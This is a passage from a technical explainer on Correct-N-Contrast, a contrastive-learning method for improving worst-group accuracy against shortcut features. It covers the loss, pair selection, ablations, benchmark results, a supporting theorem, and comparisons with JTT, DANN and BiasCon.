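In every row, the positives match the anchor's bird but not its background, and the negatives match its background but not its bird.

With two classes, an anchor and its positive always consist of one correctly classified image and one misclassified image. With more classes, the rule also pairs images that the first model misclassified in different ways. In coloured MNIST, for example, two images of the same digit might receive different wrong predictions because their colours differ. In effect, the method uses the prediction as a guess at the value of the shortcut feature. If the first model makes no mistakes, the method has no positives or negatives to draw, so the first model's training must be limited, as in JTT.

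For the first model, Zhang and colleagues chose the one whose average accuracy exceeded its worst-group accuracy by the most on a validation set with group labels, in order to find the model that relied most on the shortcut. They took its representations of the training images, compressed each to two numbers, and sorted the images into as many clusters as there were classes. They then assigned a class to each cluster, choosing the assignment that agreed best with the training labels, and used the cluster's class in place of the prediction ŷ. On Waterbirds, the clusters matched the real backgrounds more closely than the model's predictions did. All the main results use clusters, so an image counts as misclassified when it falls in another class's cluster, even if the first model's final layer classifies it correctly.

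The first model's guesses matched the background in 94.7% of cases on Waterbirds and the person's gender in 84.0% of cases on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to training or test images. Background and class agree in 95% of the training images, so a perfect bird classifier would do about as well there, even though it would leave no misclassified examples to pair. In the test images the two are unrelated, so a 94.7% match would show that the guesses closely follow the background. The CelebA figure is better evidence that the guesses follow the shortcut, since perfect hair colour predictions would match gender for only a little over half of the people.

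### The contrastive loss

The loss comes from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, who developed it for ordinary image classification. For one anchor, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_m^+ / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(z \cdot z_k^+ / \tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(z \cdot z_n^- / \tau)}$$

Here z, z_m^+ and z_n^- are the representations of the anchor, the m-th positive and the n-th negative, respectively. The index k also runs over the positives. The method first scales every representation to length 1, so the dot product z · z_m^+ is the cosine similarity of the two representations. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

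The fraction can be read as the probability of picking positive m out of all the positives and negatives, when more similar images are more likely to be picked. The loss is low when the positives get nearly all of the probability.

The second model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1 - \lambda) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

where L_CE is the average cross-entropy over all the images in the batch, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. (It has nothing to do with the λ in JTT, which is a number of copies.) The contrastive loss changes only the layers that compute the representation. Cross-entropy changes those layers and the final classification layer.

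With one positive and one negative, the contrastive loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log\left(1 + e^{(s_n - s_p)/\tau}\right)$$

where s_p is the anchor's similarity to the positive and s_n its similarity to the negative. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the second model starts out by representing mostly the background. The table compares an ordinary choice of images with the choice that Correct-N-Contrast makes.

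| Images compared with a waterbird on water | s_p | s_n | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: waterbird on water, landbird on land | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Selected: waterbird on land, landbird on water | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Selected, once the model represents the bird | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

In the ordinary case, the background already separates the two classes, so the loss is almost zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. The selected images produce a large loss for the same model. The gradient pushing the negative away is about 0.001 in the ordinary case and about 10 in the selected case, roughly 8,000 times as strong.

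On the selected images, a model that represents only the background gives the anchor and the negative the same representation. This makes s_n equal to 1, its highest possible value, so the loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. To reduce the loss further, the model has to represent something that differs between the anchor and the negative. This is usually the bird, but a large network could also memorise details of individual pictures.

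The loss can be low even if the representation still encodes the background. Suppose the bird accounts for 80% of the representation's squared length and the background for 20%, and that the codes for different birds and different backgrounds are at right angles. The selected images then have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is about 0.002. Removing the background would barely lower the loss further, yet a classification layer could still identify the background perfectly.

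### Several positives and negatives

In practice, each anchor has many positives and negatives. All the positives appear in the denominator, so their fractions sum to at most 1 and the loss for M positives cannot fall below log M. With 17 positives, this bound is 2.83. If there are also 17 negatives and all images of each kind are equally similar to the anchor, the loss is the corresponding figure in the table plus 2.83, a constant that doesn't affect training.

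The competition between positives can matter when the numbers of positives and negatives differ. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that the loss in effect treats the other positives as negatives, and that adding positives weakens the push on a hard negative, one close to the anchor. The push is proportional to the negative's share of the total probability. That share is one half if there is one positive and it is as close as the negative, but one eighteenth if there are 17 equally close positives. Correct-N-Contrast used the same number of positives and negatives on every benchmark, so when all of them are equally close, the negatives' combined share stays at one half, though it is spread over more images.

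The position of the average in the formula also matters. Suppose an anchor has two positives with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, and one negative with a similarity of 0. With the average outside the logarithm, as above, the loss is about 3.5, well over its minimum of 0.69, and most of it comes from the distant positive. If the average were inside the logarithm, the loss would already be at its minimum, because one close positive would be enough. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Khosla and colleagues measured an accuracy of 78.7% with the average outside and 67.4% with it inside. The outside version helps with shortcut removal because a few easy positives cannot make up for a waterbird on land that remains far from the anchor.

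*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that lower temperatures concentrate the loss on hard negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss pushes a negative with a similarity of 0.9 away from the anchor about 55 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.5. At 0.05, the ratio is nearly 3,000. Zhang and colleagues tried both temperatures and used 0.1 for Waterbirds and CivilComments and 0.05 for coloured MNIST and CelebA.

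This concentration should make an impure error set less harmful, at least early in training. A landbird on land may end up among the negatives for a waterbird on water because the first model misclassified it for a reason unrelated to the background. If the model being trained represents backgrounds, it will place that image far from the anchor, and the image will contribute almost nothing to the loss. JTT would give the image as many extra copies as any other error.

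### Why the class labels are not enough

Khosla and colleagues drew a random batch of images, without using a first model, and treated all those of the anchor's class as positives and all the others as negatives. On Waterbirds, this produces few useful comparisons. If an anchor, a positive and a negative are drawn at random with equal numbers from each class, the positive shares the anchor's background and the negative doesn't in about 86% of cases, so the background alone is enough to tell them apart. In only about 5% of cases does the positive's background differ from the anchor's while the negative's matches it, which is the pattern Correct-N-Contrast is designed to select.

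Khosla and colleagues prove that hard comparisons have much larger gradients in this loss. They present this as an advantage because older contrastive methods needed a separate search for hard examples. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the larger gradients make it unnecessary to select these cases deliberately, by choosing both positives and negatives by class alone. They also tested two partial versions that kept their rule for positives but relaxed the one for negatives. The table gives worst-group accuracy and an estimate of how much information the representation contains about the shortcut. The estimate is 0 if the representation contains no such information and about 0.69 if it reveals the shortcut completely.

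| Choice of pairs | Waterbirds: accuracy | Waterbirds: information about background | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: information about gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3% | 0.48 | 61.5% | 0.32 |
| Negatives by class only | 82.2% | 0.16 | 79.2% | 0.24 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 86.1% | 0.02 | 75.0% | 0.21 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 0.002 | 88.8% | 0.15 |

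Choosing examples by class alone did no better on Waterbirds than ordinary training, which scored 62.6%. Focusing more on hard comparisons was therefore not enough, probably because the network could memorise the rare exceptions, as it does with cross-entropy. On CelebA, the same loss improved on ordinary training, which scored 47.7%, but remained far behind the full method.

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from choosing the positives by prediction, while the choice of negatives made a bigger difference on CelebA. Choosing negatives by prediction alone admits images of the anchor's class, which the loss then wrongly pushes away from the anchor. This version was also unstable on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points over three runs.

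The information estimates show that, compared with choosing examples by class alone, the method removed nearly all the information about the background on Waterbirds but only about half of the information about gender on CelebA. Gender affects much of a face, including the hair, so this shortcut may be harder to separate from the core feature than a pasted background. Worst-group accuracy was still as high on CelebA as on Waterbirds. A classifier can evidently do well on the minority groups while its representation contains the shortcut, if the final layer makes little use of it.

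### Building and training on a batch

Zhang and colleagues use each group of images twice, in what they call two-sided batches. The first anchor is an image that the first model classified correctly, and it is compared with its positives and negatives. The first positive then becomes the new anchor. Its positives are correctly classified images of the same class, and its negatives are a new set of images for which the first model made the same prediction as for the new anchor. For example, a waterbird on water is first compared with waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A waterbird on land then becomes the anchor and is compared with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The model therefore has to ignore the background whether or not the anchor's background is typical of its class.

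On Waterbirds, the second model was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, which had already been trained on ImageNet. The main settings were:

- 17 positives and 17 negatives for each anchor, which makes 68 images in a two-sided batch
- a temperature of 0.1 and a contrastive weight λ of 0.75
- a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.001
- one update of the parameters for every 32 batches
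- 5 epochs of training

The researchers trained the first model for 300 epochs with a weight decay of 1. As with JTT, they tuned the settings on a validation set with group labels.

They tested three of their design choices on Waterbirds by changing one at a time. The accuracies are averages over three runs, and the number after ± is the standard deviation of the worst-group accuracy.

| Version | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
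|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.5% ± 0.3 | 90.9% |
| One-sided batches | 85.2% ± 3.6 | 90.1% |
| Representation first, classification layer afterwards | 84.0% ± 1.7 | 87.7% |
| With a projection head | 82.4% ± 1.8 | 88.7% |

The evidence is weakest for two-sided batches, because the 3.3-point drop is smaller than the one-sided version's standard deviation. Their more certain benefit may be that results vary less between runs.

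For the third row, the researchers trained the representation with the contrastive loss alone, then froze it and trained the final layer with cross-entropy, as Khosla and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training everything together works better because cross-entropy helps to separate the classes and keeps average error low. When they left the representation unfrozen in the second step, ordinary training on the original data undid the effect of the contrastive loss, and a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy returned. Fine-tuning such a model later on data with the same shortcut should cause the same problem.

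A projection head is a small extra network between the representation and the contrastive loss. Khosla and colleagues use one to turn 2,048 numbers into 128 and discard it after training. In ordinary contrastive learning, the projection head allows the loss to remove information from the 128 numbers while the representation keeps it. This is useful when the positives are altered copies of the same picture, because training copies with different colours to match might otherwise remove colour information that a later task needs. In Correct-N-Contrast, the differences between an anchor and its positives are supposed to be shortcuts, so there is no reason to preserve them. Zhang and colleagues apply the loss to the representation itself, and they found that adding a projection head lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points.

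The second stage can take much longer than training the first model. On a single graphics processor, it took 32.2 hours on CelebA, compared with 3 hours for the first model, and 37.6 hours on CivilComments, compared with 3.1. On Waterbirds the times were similar, at 1.8 hours for the second stage and 1.5 for the first model. SpuCo, a software package for research on shortcuts, includes an implementation of the method.

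### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives the worst-group test accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report, with average accuracy in brackets. Their coloured MNIST has five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of training images have the colour that matches their class.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO (uses group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.0% (20.1%) | 74.5% (90.2%) | 77.4% (90.9%) | 78.5% (90.6%) |
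| Waterbirds | 62.6% (97.3%) | 83.8% (89.3%) | 88.5% (90.9%) | 89.9% (92.0%) |
| CelebA | 47.7% (94.9%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 88.9% (93.9%) |
| CivilComments | 58.6% (92.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.9% (81.7%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

On the three image datasets, Correct-N-Contrast had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods that don't use training-set group labels, and it came within 1.4 points of group DRO. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that it beat JTT by an average of 3.6 points across all four datasets.

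The size of the advantage over JTT depends on which paper's JTT results are used. Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds, not 83.8%. Against their results, the gain is 1.8 points instead of 4.7, and average accuracy is 2.4 points lower than JTT's instead of 1.6 points higher. The CelebA result is more secure because JTT's figure is nearly the same in both papers and the gain of more than 7 points is several times the standard deviation. However, average accuracy on CelebA was less than 2 points above JTT's and still 4 points below group DRO's.

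On coloured MNIST, Correct-N-Contrast beat JTT by 2.9 points, but the standard deviation was 3.0 points for Correct-N-Contrast and 2.4 for JTT. George, which clusters the first model's representations and then applies group DRO to the clusters, reached 76.4%. Some baselines may also have needed better tuning. Learning from Failure scored 0.0% in the worst group and 25.0% on average, although Nam and colleagues had reported 63.4% for it on their ten-digit version with the same share of exceptions. The two versions differ in more than the number of classes, but the gap is large.

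The method fails most clearly on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy was no better than JTT's and its average accuracy was 9.4 points lower, so it made about twice as many errors. This is probably because a two-sided batch contains equal numbers from each class when there are two classes. Half of the comments the second model saw were therefore toxic, although most comments in the dataset are not, and a model trained on such batches will tend to predict "toxic" too often. JTT changes the class balance less, since it makes only six copies of each misclassified comment on this dataset. The first model's errors may also not reveal the shortcut, since in JTT they mostly identified toxic comments. If the same is true of the clusters, the positives and negatives would not differ systematically in the shortcut, and the contrastive loss would have no shortcut to remove.

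To measure how much the imperfect guesses reduced accuracy, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the true values of the shortcut feature. Worst-group accuracy rose to 80.6% on coloured MNIST, 90.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA. Better guesses could therefore have added at most a point or two to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The true values raised average accuracy on CelebA by more, from 89.9% to 92.6%.

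### How much the contrastive loss adds

Correct-N-Contrast adds a contrastive loss and also changes how often the second model trains on each image. On Waterbirds, a two-sided batch contains 17 images from each combination of class and prediction. If the predictions match the background perfectly, a quarter of each batch consists of waterbirds on land, which make up only 1.2% of the training set. The cross-entropy part of the loss therefore already benefits from rebalancing, as in JTT, and the groups are more evenly balanced than in JTT's upweighted data.

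Choosing pairs by class alone makes the comparisons less informative and also fills the batches with majority images again, so the experiment on the choice of pairs does not separate the two effects. The fall to 62.3% shows that the first model's predictions are valuable, but it does not show that a contrastive loss is the best way to use them.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' baselines suggests how much the batches matter. Predictive Group Invariance trains a classifier to give similar predicted probabilities to images of the same class from different inferred groups. With ordinary random batches, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 51.0%. The researchers then built its batches from anchors, positives and negatives, as in their own method, and report 79.5%. Most of that 28.5-point gain must come from the batches. Correct-N-Contrast still scored 9 points higher on Waterbirds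 and 3.5 points higher on CelebA (88.8% vs. 85.3%), so the batches don't explain all of its accuracy. Part of the remaining difference could come from the inferred groups, which the two methods obtain differently.

The coloured MNIST results come closer to isolating the effect of the contrastive loss. The researchers' version of JTT copied each misclassified image about 1,100 times, so that misclassified images were as common as correctly classified ones for each predicted class. This gave nearly the same balance as the contrastive batches. JTT's worst-group accuracy of 74.5% is within the noise of Correct-N-Contrast's 77.4%. As the researchers increased the contrastive weight λ, Correct-N-Contrast's worst-group accuracy rose from 70.4% at 0.2 to 74.2% at 0.4, 75.3% at 0.6 and 77.4% at 0.8, then fell to 75.8% at 0.9. At 0.2, the method did worse than JTT. In a separate test, Correct-N-Contrast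 still did better than JTT when both used the same artificially noisy predictions.

When given the true values of the shortcut feature, Correct-N-Contrast beat group DRO by 2.1 points on coloured MNIST, 0.2 on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA, so a contrastive loss adds very little on the two photographic datasets when the groups are known. Correct-N-Contrast's larger advantage over JTT probably comes from some combination of better guesses from clustering, balanced batches, and a loss that is less sensitive to wrong guesses. A run with λ = 0 on the same batches would show how much the loss contributes, but the reported values of λ start at 0.2.

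Later work on medical images also suggests that balancing is a strong competitor. *SpurCon* (2026) combines a weighted supervised contrastive loss with shortcut labels that it predicts from a few labelled examples. It had the best scores on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, but its main competitor there was a simple baseline that weighted each predicted group in inverse proportion to its size.

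## Why closer representations can protect the worst group

A network's final layer receives only an image's representation. If a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water have nearly the same representation, the final layer produces nearly the same output for both, so a network that does well on one group will also do well on the other. Zhang and colleagues formalized this idea in a theorem to justify moving the representations of such images closer together. The theorem's conditions also show what else a training method has to do.

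### The alignment loss

Take two groups, G and G′, that share a class but differ in the shortcut feature. The alignment loss is the average distance between their representations, over all pairs with one image from each group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|} \sum_{x \in G} \sum_{x' \in G'} \lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert$$

Here z(x) is the representation of image x. If a class has more than two groups, the theorem uses the pair with the largest alignment loss.

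The theorem also needs three constants. The final layer can stretch the distance between two representations by a factor of at most B. The loss changes by at most C₁ times any change in that layer's outputs, a property called Lipschitz continuity. No single loss exceeds C₂. For a class with k groups, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{average}} \;\le\; B\,C_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} \;+\; \max_g \, C_2 \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

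The left side is the gap between the expected loss in the class's worst group and the class's average expected loss. On the right, n_g is the number of sampled images in group g. The proof has five steps.

1. Take one image from each of two groups. If their representations are a distance d apart, the final layer's outputs are at most Bd apart.
2. The two images have the same correct label, so their losses differ by at most C₁Bd.
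3. Average over all pairs. The two groups' average losses on the sample differ by at most BC₁ times the alignment loss.
4. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n bounded random values is likely to be from its expected value. Applying it to both groups adds the sampling term.
5. The class's average loss is a weighted mean of its groups' losses. The worst group therefore cannot exceed it by more than the largest difference between two groups.

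Step 2 fails if the images have different labels, because two images with identical outputs then have different losses. The theorem therefore supports pulling images together only within a class.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images. With two groups per class, 95% confidence and losses between 0 and 1, the sampling term alone is √(8 log 40 / 56), or about 0.73. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, the theorem guarantees very little here, even with perfect alignment. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA the term is about 0.15, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2,950 images in the smallest group. The proof is looser than it needs to be, since the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality, with a separate allowance for each group of waterbirds, gives about 0.24 instead of 0.73.

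Even with a tighter constant, the guarantee would be sound only for images that the network has not trained on. Hoeffding's inequality requires a network that was fixed before the images were sampled, but training fits the network to its training images. A network can fit every training image and still fail on the worst test group, as happens on Waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues did use test images for their measurements.

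*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves that representations can be perfectly aligned on training examples but not on new ones. In its linear model, each example has a class, such as dog or cat, and a subclass, such as fluffy or not fluffy. Every solution that minimises its supervised contrastive loss gives all training examples of a class the same representation, so the alignment loss is zero. Yet for some of these solutions, a linear classifier can still use the representations of new examples to predict almost perfectly which animals are fluffy. With the smallest-weight solution, the representations contain no information about the subclass. In the paper's experiments with gradient descent, the representations encoded the subclass early in training and lost it later.

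Xue and colleagues regard this loss of information as a failure, since a later task may need the subclass. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) likewise explains how to preserve variation within a class, by mixing the supervised loss with one that doesn't use labels. If the subclass is a shortcut, though, the aim is to lose it. But the 2023 proofs assume that every combination of class and subclass is equally common, which isn't true of a dataset with a shortcut. The balanced batches of Correct-N-Contrast come closer to that assumption than the original data do.

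The theorem also limits only the gap between groups, so training has to keep the average loss low separately. A network that gives every image the same representation has perfect alignment and no gap, but it cannot tell a waterbird from a landbird. The theorem also doesn't compare different classes. Zhang and colleagues extend it to the worst group of any class, but the extended bound divides the average loss by the rarest class's share of the data, which multiplies that loss by about 4.3 on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA.

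Finally, the theorem is about the true groups, but the method has to guess them, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. In the earlier example of 1,000 images with an imperfect first model, pairing each misclassified waterbird with each correctly classified one produces different backgrounds in only about 61% of pairs. Bringing the pairs closer would limit the gap between the guessed groups, but the gap between the true groups could remain larger.

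### Measuring alignment and information

The theorem is too weak to predict accuracy, so the case for alignment rests mostly on experiments. Zhang and colleagues measured the alignment loss and also how much information the representation contains about the shortcut. For the second measure, they fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to predict the shortcut feature a from the representation z. They then calculated

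$$\hat{I}(A;Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z} \sum_{a} p(a \mid z) \log \frac{p(a \mid z)}{p(a)}$$

where p(a) is the overall frequency of a, and |Z| is the number of images. With two equally common backgrounds, the estimate is 0.37 if the regression is 90% sure of the background of every image, just over half the maximum of 0.69. They estimated the information about the class in the same way. The formula uses the regression's confidence and does not check whether its answers are right, so an overconfident regression would inflate the estimate. It can also miss information that only a nonlinear classifier could extract.

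When small networks were trained in the ordinary way on coloured MNIST, worst-group accuracy fell as the share of digits with the matching colour rose. The alignment loss also rose, and the representations had more information about colour and less about the digit. Worst-group accuracy dropped most when a representation had more information about colour than about the digit, even if it still had plenty about the digit. JTT produced representations with more information about the digit than about colour at many settings where ordinary training did not, but only Correct-N-Contrast did so when 99.9% of the digits had their matching colour.

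These trends agree with the theorem, but they do not show that better alignment causes better accuracy. A stronger correlation makes colour more predictive during training, and greater reliance on colour could worsen all the measurements at once. A more direct test is to keep the dataset the same and change the loss.

### Minimising the alignment loss directly

Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss itself. They kept the same batches and still trained the network with cross-entropy, but the new loss pulled anchors and positives together without pushing negatives away.

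The accuracies in the paper's table for the alignment-loss version cannot be right as printed. On Waterbirds, they are 82.3% on average and 88.9% in the worst group, but an average cannot be lower than its lowest component. CelebA has the same problem. According to the accompanying text, the contrastive loss did better on both measures, which is true if the two columns are swapped for the alignment-loss version. The figures below are based on that assumption.

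The table compares this version with Correct-N-Contrast and the other ways of choosing pairs on Waterbirds.

| Training loss and pairs | Alignment loss | Information about class | Information about background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, pairs by class only | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 62.3% |
| Contrastive, negatives by class only | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 82.2% |
| Contrastive, negatives by prediction only | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 86.1% |
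| Correct-N-Contrast | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 88.5% |
| Alignment loss, no negatives | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 82.3% |

Removing the negatives gave by far the best alignment, but worst-group accuracy fell by 6.2 points and average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.9%. The representation lost information about the bird and gained a lot of information about the background. On CelebA, the alignment loss improved from 0.30 to 0.26, but worst-group accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.3% and average accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.9%. The amount of information about gender in the representation barely changed.

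Alignment also predicts worst-group accuracy poorly among the four contrastive versions on Waterbirds. The version with negatives chosen by class has better alignment than the one with negatives chosen by prediction, but its worst-group accuracy is 3.9 points lower. The amount of information the representations contain about the background correctly ranks all four versions by worst-group accuracy.

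Alignment can improve while the shortcut stays. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is +b for waterbirds and −b for landbirds, and the second is +w for water backgrounds and −w for land. Two waterbirds on different backgrounds are 2w apart. With b = 1 and w = 0.3, the alignment loss is 0.6. With b = w = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.2, but the background is now as prominent as the bird. The final layer also needs weights ten times as large to separate the classes as widely as before. The theorem depends on the product of B and the alignment loss, which has risen from 0.6 to 2.

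A contrastive loss penalises the second representation. The loss compares only directions, so shrinking all the numbers together does not reduce it. In the first representation, a waterbird on water has a similarity of 0.83 to a waterbird on land and −0.83 to a landbird on water. In the second, both similarities are 0. With one positive and one negative, the loss is almost zero for the first representation and 0.69 for the second.

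The version without negatives used the same balanced batches as the full Correct-N-Contrast method and did clearly worse, so balanced batches alone do not guarantee the full method's accuracy. However, the alignment loss may have reduced that version's accuracy, or it may have needed a different weight relative to cross-entropy.

### What the negatives contribute

Negatives can also weaken a shortcut if they share it with the anchor. *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) uses this idea to remove unwanted information. As *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) explains, if the anchor, positives and negatives all have the same gender, the network cannot use gender to tell positives from negatives. Encoding gender would raise all the similarities by the same amount, which cancels out in the contrastive loss.

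Correct-N-Contrast pairs each anchor with positives that are meant to differ from it in the shortcut, here the background, so encoding the background increases the loss instead of leaving it unchanged.

A later theorem includes both requirements. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula for the error rate in the worst group, using a model with normally distributed representations. In the usual case, where the minority groups do worst, it is

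$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Phi\left(\frac{S - K}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. S measures how much the final layer relies on differences between groups of the same class, and K how much it relies on differences between classes when the shortcut is the same. Each is the size of the average difference multiplied by how closely the final layer's weights line up with it.

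If K is 3 and S is 1, the error rate is 16%. Removing the shortcut, so that S is 0, lowers the error rate to 7%. Halving both K and S instead raises it from 16% to 31%, even though the classifier relies less on the shortcut. Unlike the alignment loss, S can also be small when the representation contains the shortcut but the final layer ignores it, as may have happened with Correct-N-Contrast on CelebA.

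Park and colleagues developed a training method that uses group labels to penalise S and reward K. On coloured MNIST with 95% of the digits in the matching colour, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either one alone, and 72.8% with the best combination. These gains are small but consistent with the formula. On Waterbirds, their method reached 91.2%. This is well above the 78.6% they list for group DRO, but no better than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues had obtained with group DRO.

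The choice of pairs also matters in contrastive learning more generally. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) argues that the pairs determine which features help tell examples apart, and therefore which ones a network learns. A network can minimise the loss without learning all the relevant features. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) found that a network trained with a contrastive loss to match images with captions mainly learns the easiest shared features that are sufficient for the match, and suppresses the rest.

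More data may not help if the comparisons stay the same. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) studied networks that match sounds with text. Adding examples that explicitly described a suppressed attribute did not make the network learn it, but changing the structure of the training data did. This suggests two risks for Correct-N-Contrast. The network may learn only the easiest core feature, such as plumage colour, and miss others, such as the beak. And if the positives share a second shortcut with the anchor but the negatives do not, the loss will reward the network for using it.

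### Matching whole domains instead of classes

An older way to make representations more alike comes from domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data, or domain, has to work on another. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains an extra classifier to predict an image's domain from its representation. The main network learns to classify the images while making the extra classifier fail.

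Zhang and colleagues adapted DANN to their benchmarks by giving it class labels for all the training images and using the first model's predictions to split the images into two domains. One version split them by predicted class, as a guess at each image's background. The other split them by whether the prediction was correct, as a guess at the majority and minority groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

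| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) |
| DANN, domains by predicted class | 37.4% (87.6%) | 28.1% (94.6%) |
| DANN, domains by correct or incorrect prediction | 67.3% (83.6%) | 47.2% (88.7%) |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) |

The first version did far worse than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DANN aligns the domains without regard to the classes in them. This is harmful in Waterbirds because 85.2% of the training birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. If the representations from both backgrounds had exactly the same distribution, any final layer would predict "waterbird" equally often on both. The error rates on the two backgrounds would then add up to at least 83.6%, the difference between the two shares.

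*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind, which shows that when the mix of classes differs between domains, aligning the domains better forces a higher combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the same conclusion.

The second version avoids this conflict if the first model misclassifies exactly the minority groups, because waterbirds make up about 23% of both the majority and the minority images. Real errors don't match those groups exactly. By the earlier estimates for JTT on Waterbirds, waterbirds made up about 72% of the misclassified images and 20% of the correctly classified ones. If Zhang and colleagues' first model made similar errors, matching the two domains would again have worked against classifying the birds.

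Having the same mix of classes in both domains is not enough either. The 2019 paper gives an example in which the representations and the class mix both match perfectly, yet the error rates on the two domains add up to 100%. Training on labels from both domains, as Zhang and colleagues did, should discourage this solution.

Correct-N-Contrast avoids the conflict by pulling together only images of the same class, so the classes can stay apart no matter how unevenly they are spread across the backgrounds. DANN is therefore a weak baseline. An adversarial method that matched the domains separately within each class, closer to what the 2020 paper proposes, would better test whether the contrastive loss itself has an advantage.

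## Other similarity losses and when each applies

Correct-N-Contrast uses a first model to guess each image's shortcut feature. Researchers have developed other similarity losses for different situations, such as when shortcut labels are already available and no guessing is needed, or when someone may want to adjust only the last layers of a large pretrained network. These losses differ mainly in how they treat images of the anchor's own class. To make the differences easier to see, the examples all use the same anchor, a waterbird on water.

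### When the shortcut has labels

With shortcut labels, the positives can be exactly the images that share the anchor's class but not its shortcut feature. Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, call this the bias-contrastive loss, or BiasCon. For anchor i, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiasCon}} = -\frac{1}{|J|} \sum_{j \in J} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

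J is the set of positives in the batch, here the waterbirds on land, and a runs over every image in the batch except the anchor. Images outside J appear only in the denominator, so the loss pushes them all away from the anchor, including the other waterbirds on water. Correct-N-Contrast would leave those waterbirds out of the comparison. Hong and Yang add cross-entropy, which helps keep images of the same class together.

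Positives are rare in a random batch, so the method samples each image at a rate inversely proportional to how common its shortcut feature is within its class, up to a cap. Without the cap, the method would draw each Waterbirds image with an unusual background about 19 times as often as one with the usual background.

Hong and Yang tested the BiasCon loss on Biased-MNIST, in which each digit usually has its own background colour. When 99.9% of the training images had the usual colour, ordinary training scored 11.8% on test images without this correlation, barely better than guessing, while BiasCon scored 94.5%.

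Much of that gain depends on the rest of the training procedure. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment without the extra sampling or colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours during training, and BiasCon scored only 15.1%. Without the extra sampling, when 0.1% of images are exceptions, fewer than one in five batches of 200 images contain an exception, so most batches have no positives. Colour jitter also weakens a colour shortcut directly. With 1% exceptions, BiasCon scored 97.7% in both papers.

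Hong and Yang also propose the bias-balanced loss, a correction to cross-entropy that doesn't compare pairs of examples. During training, it adds log p(y | b) to the network's output for each class y, where b is the image's background. At test time, the network runs without this term. In Waterbirds, waterbirds make up 85% of the training birds on water and 1.6% of those on land. If the network's outputs for the two classes are equal, a waterbird therefore has a loss of about 0.16 on water and 4.1 on land. The added term already accounts for the background, so learning to use the background would do little to reduce the loss.

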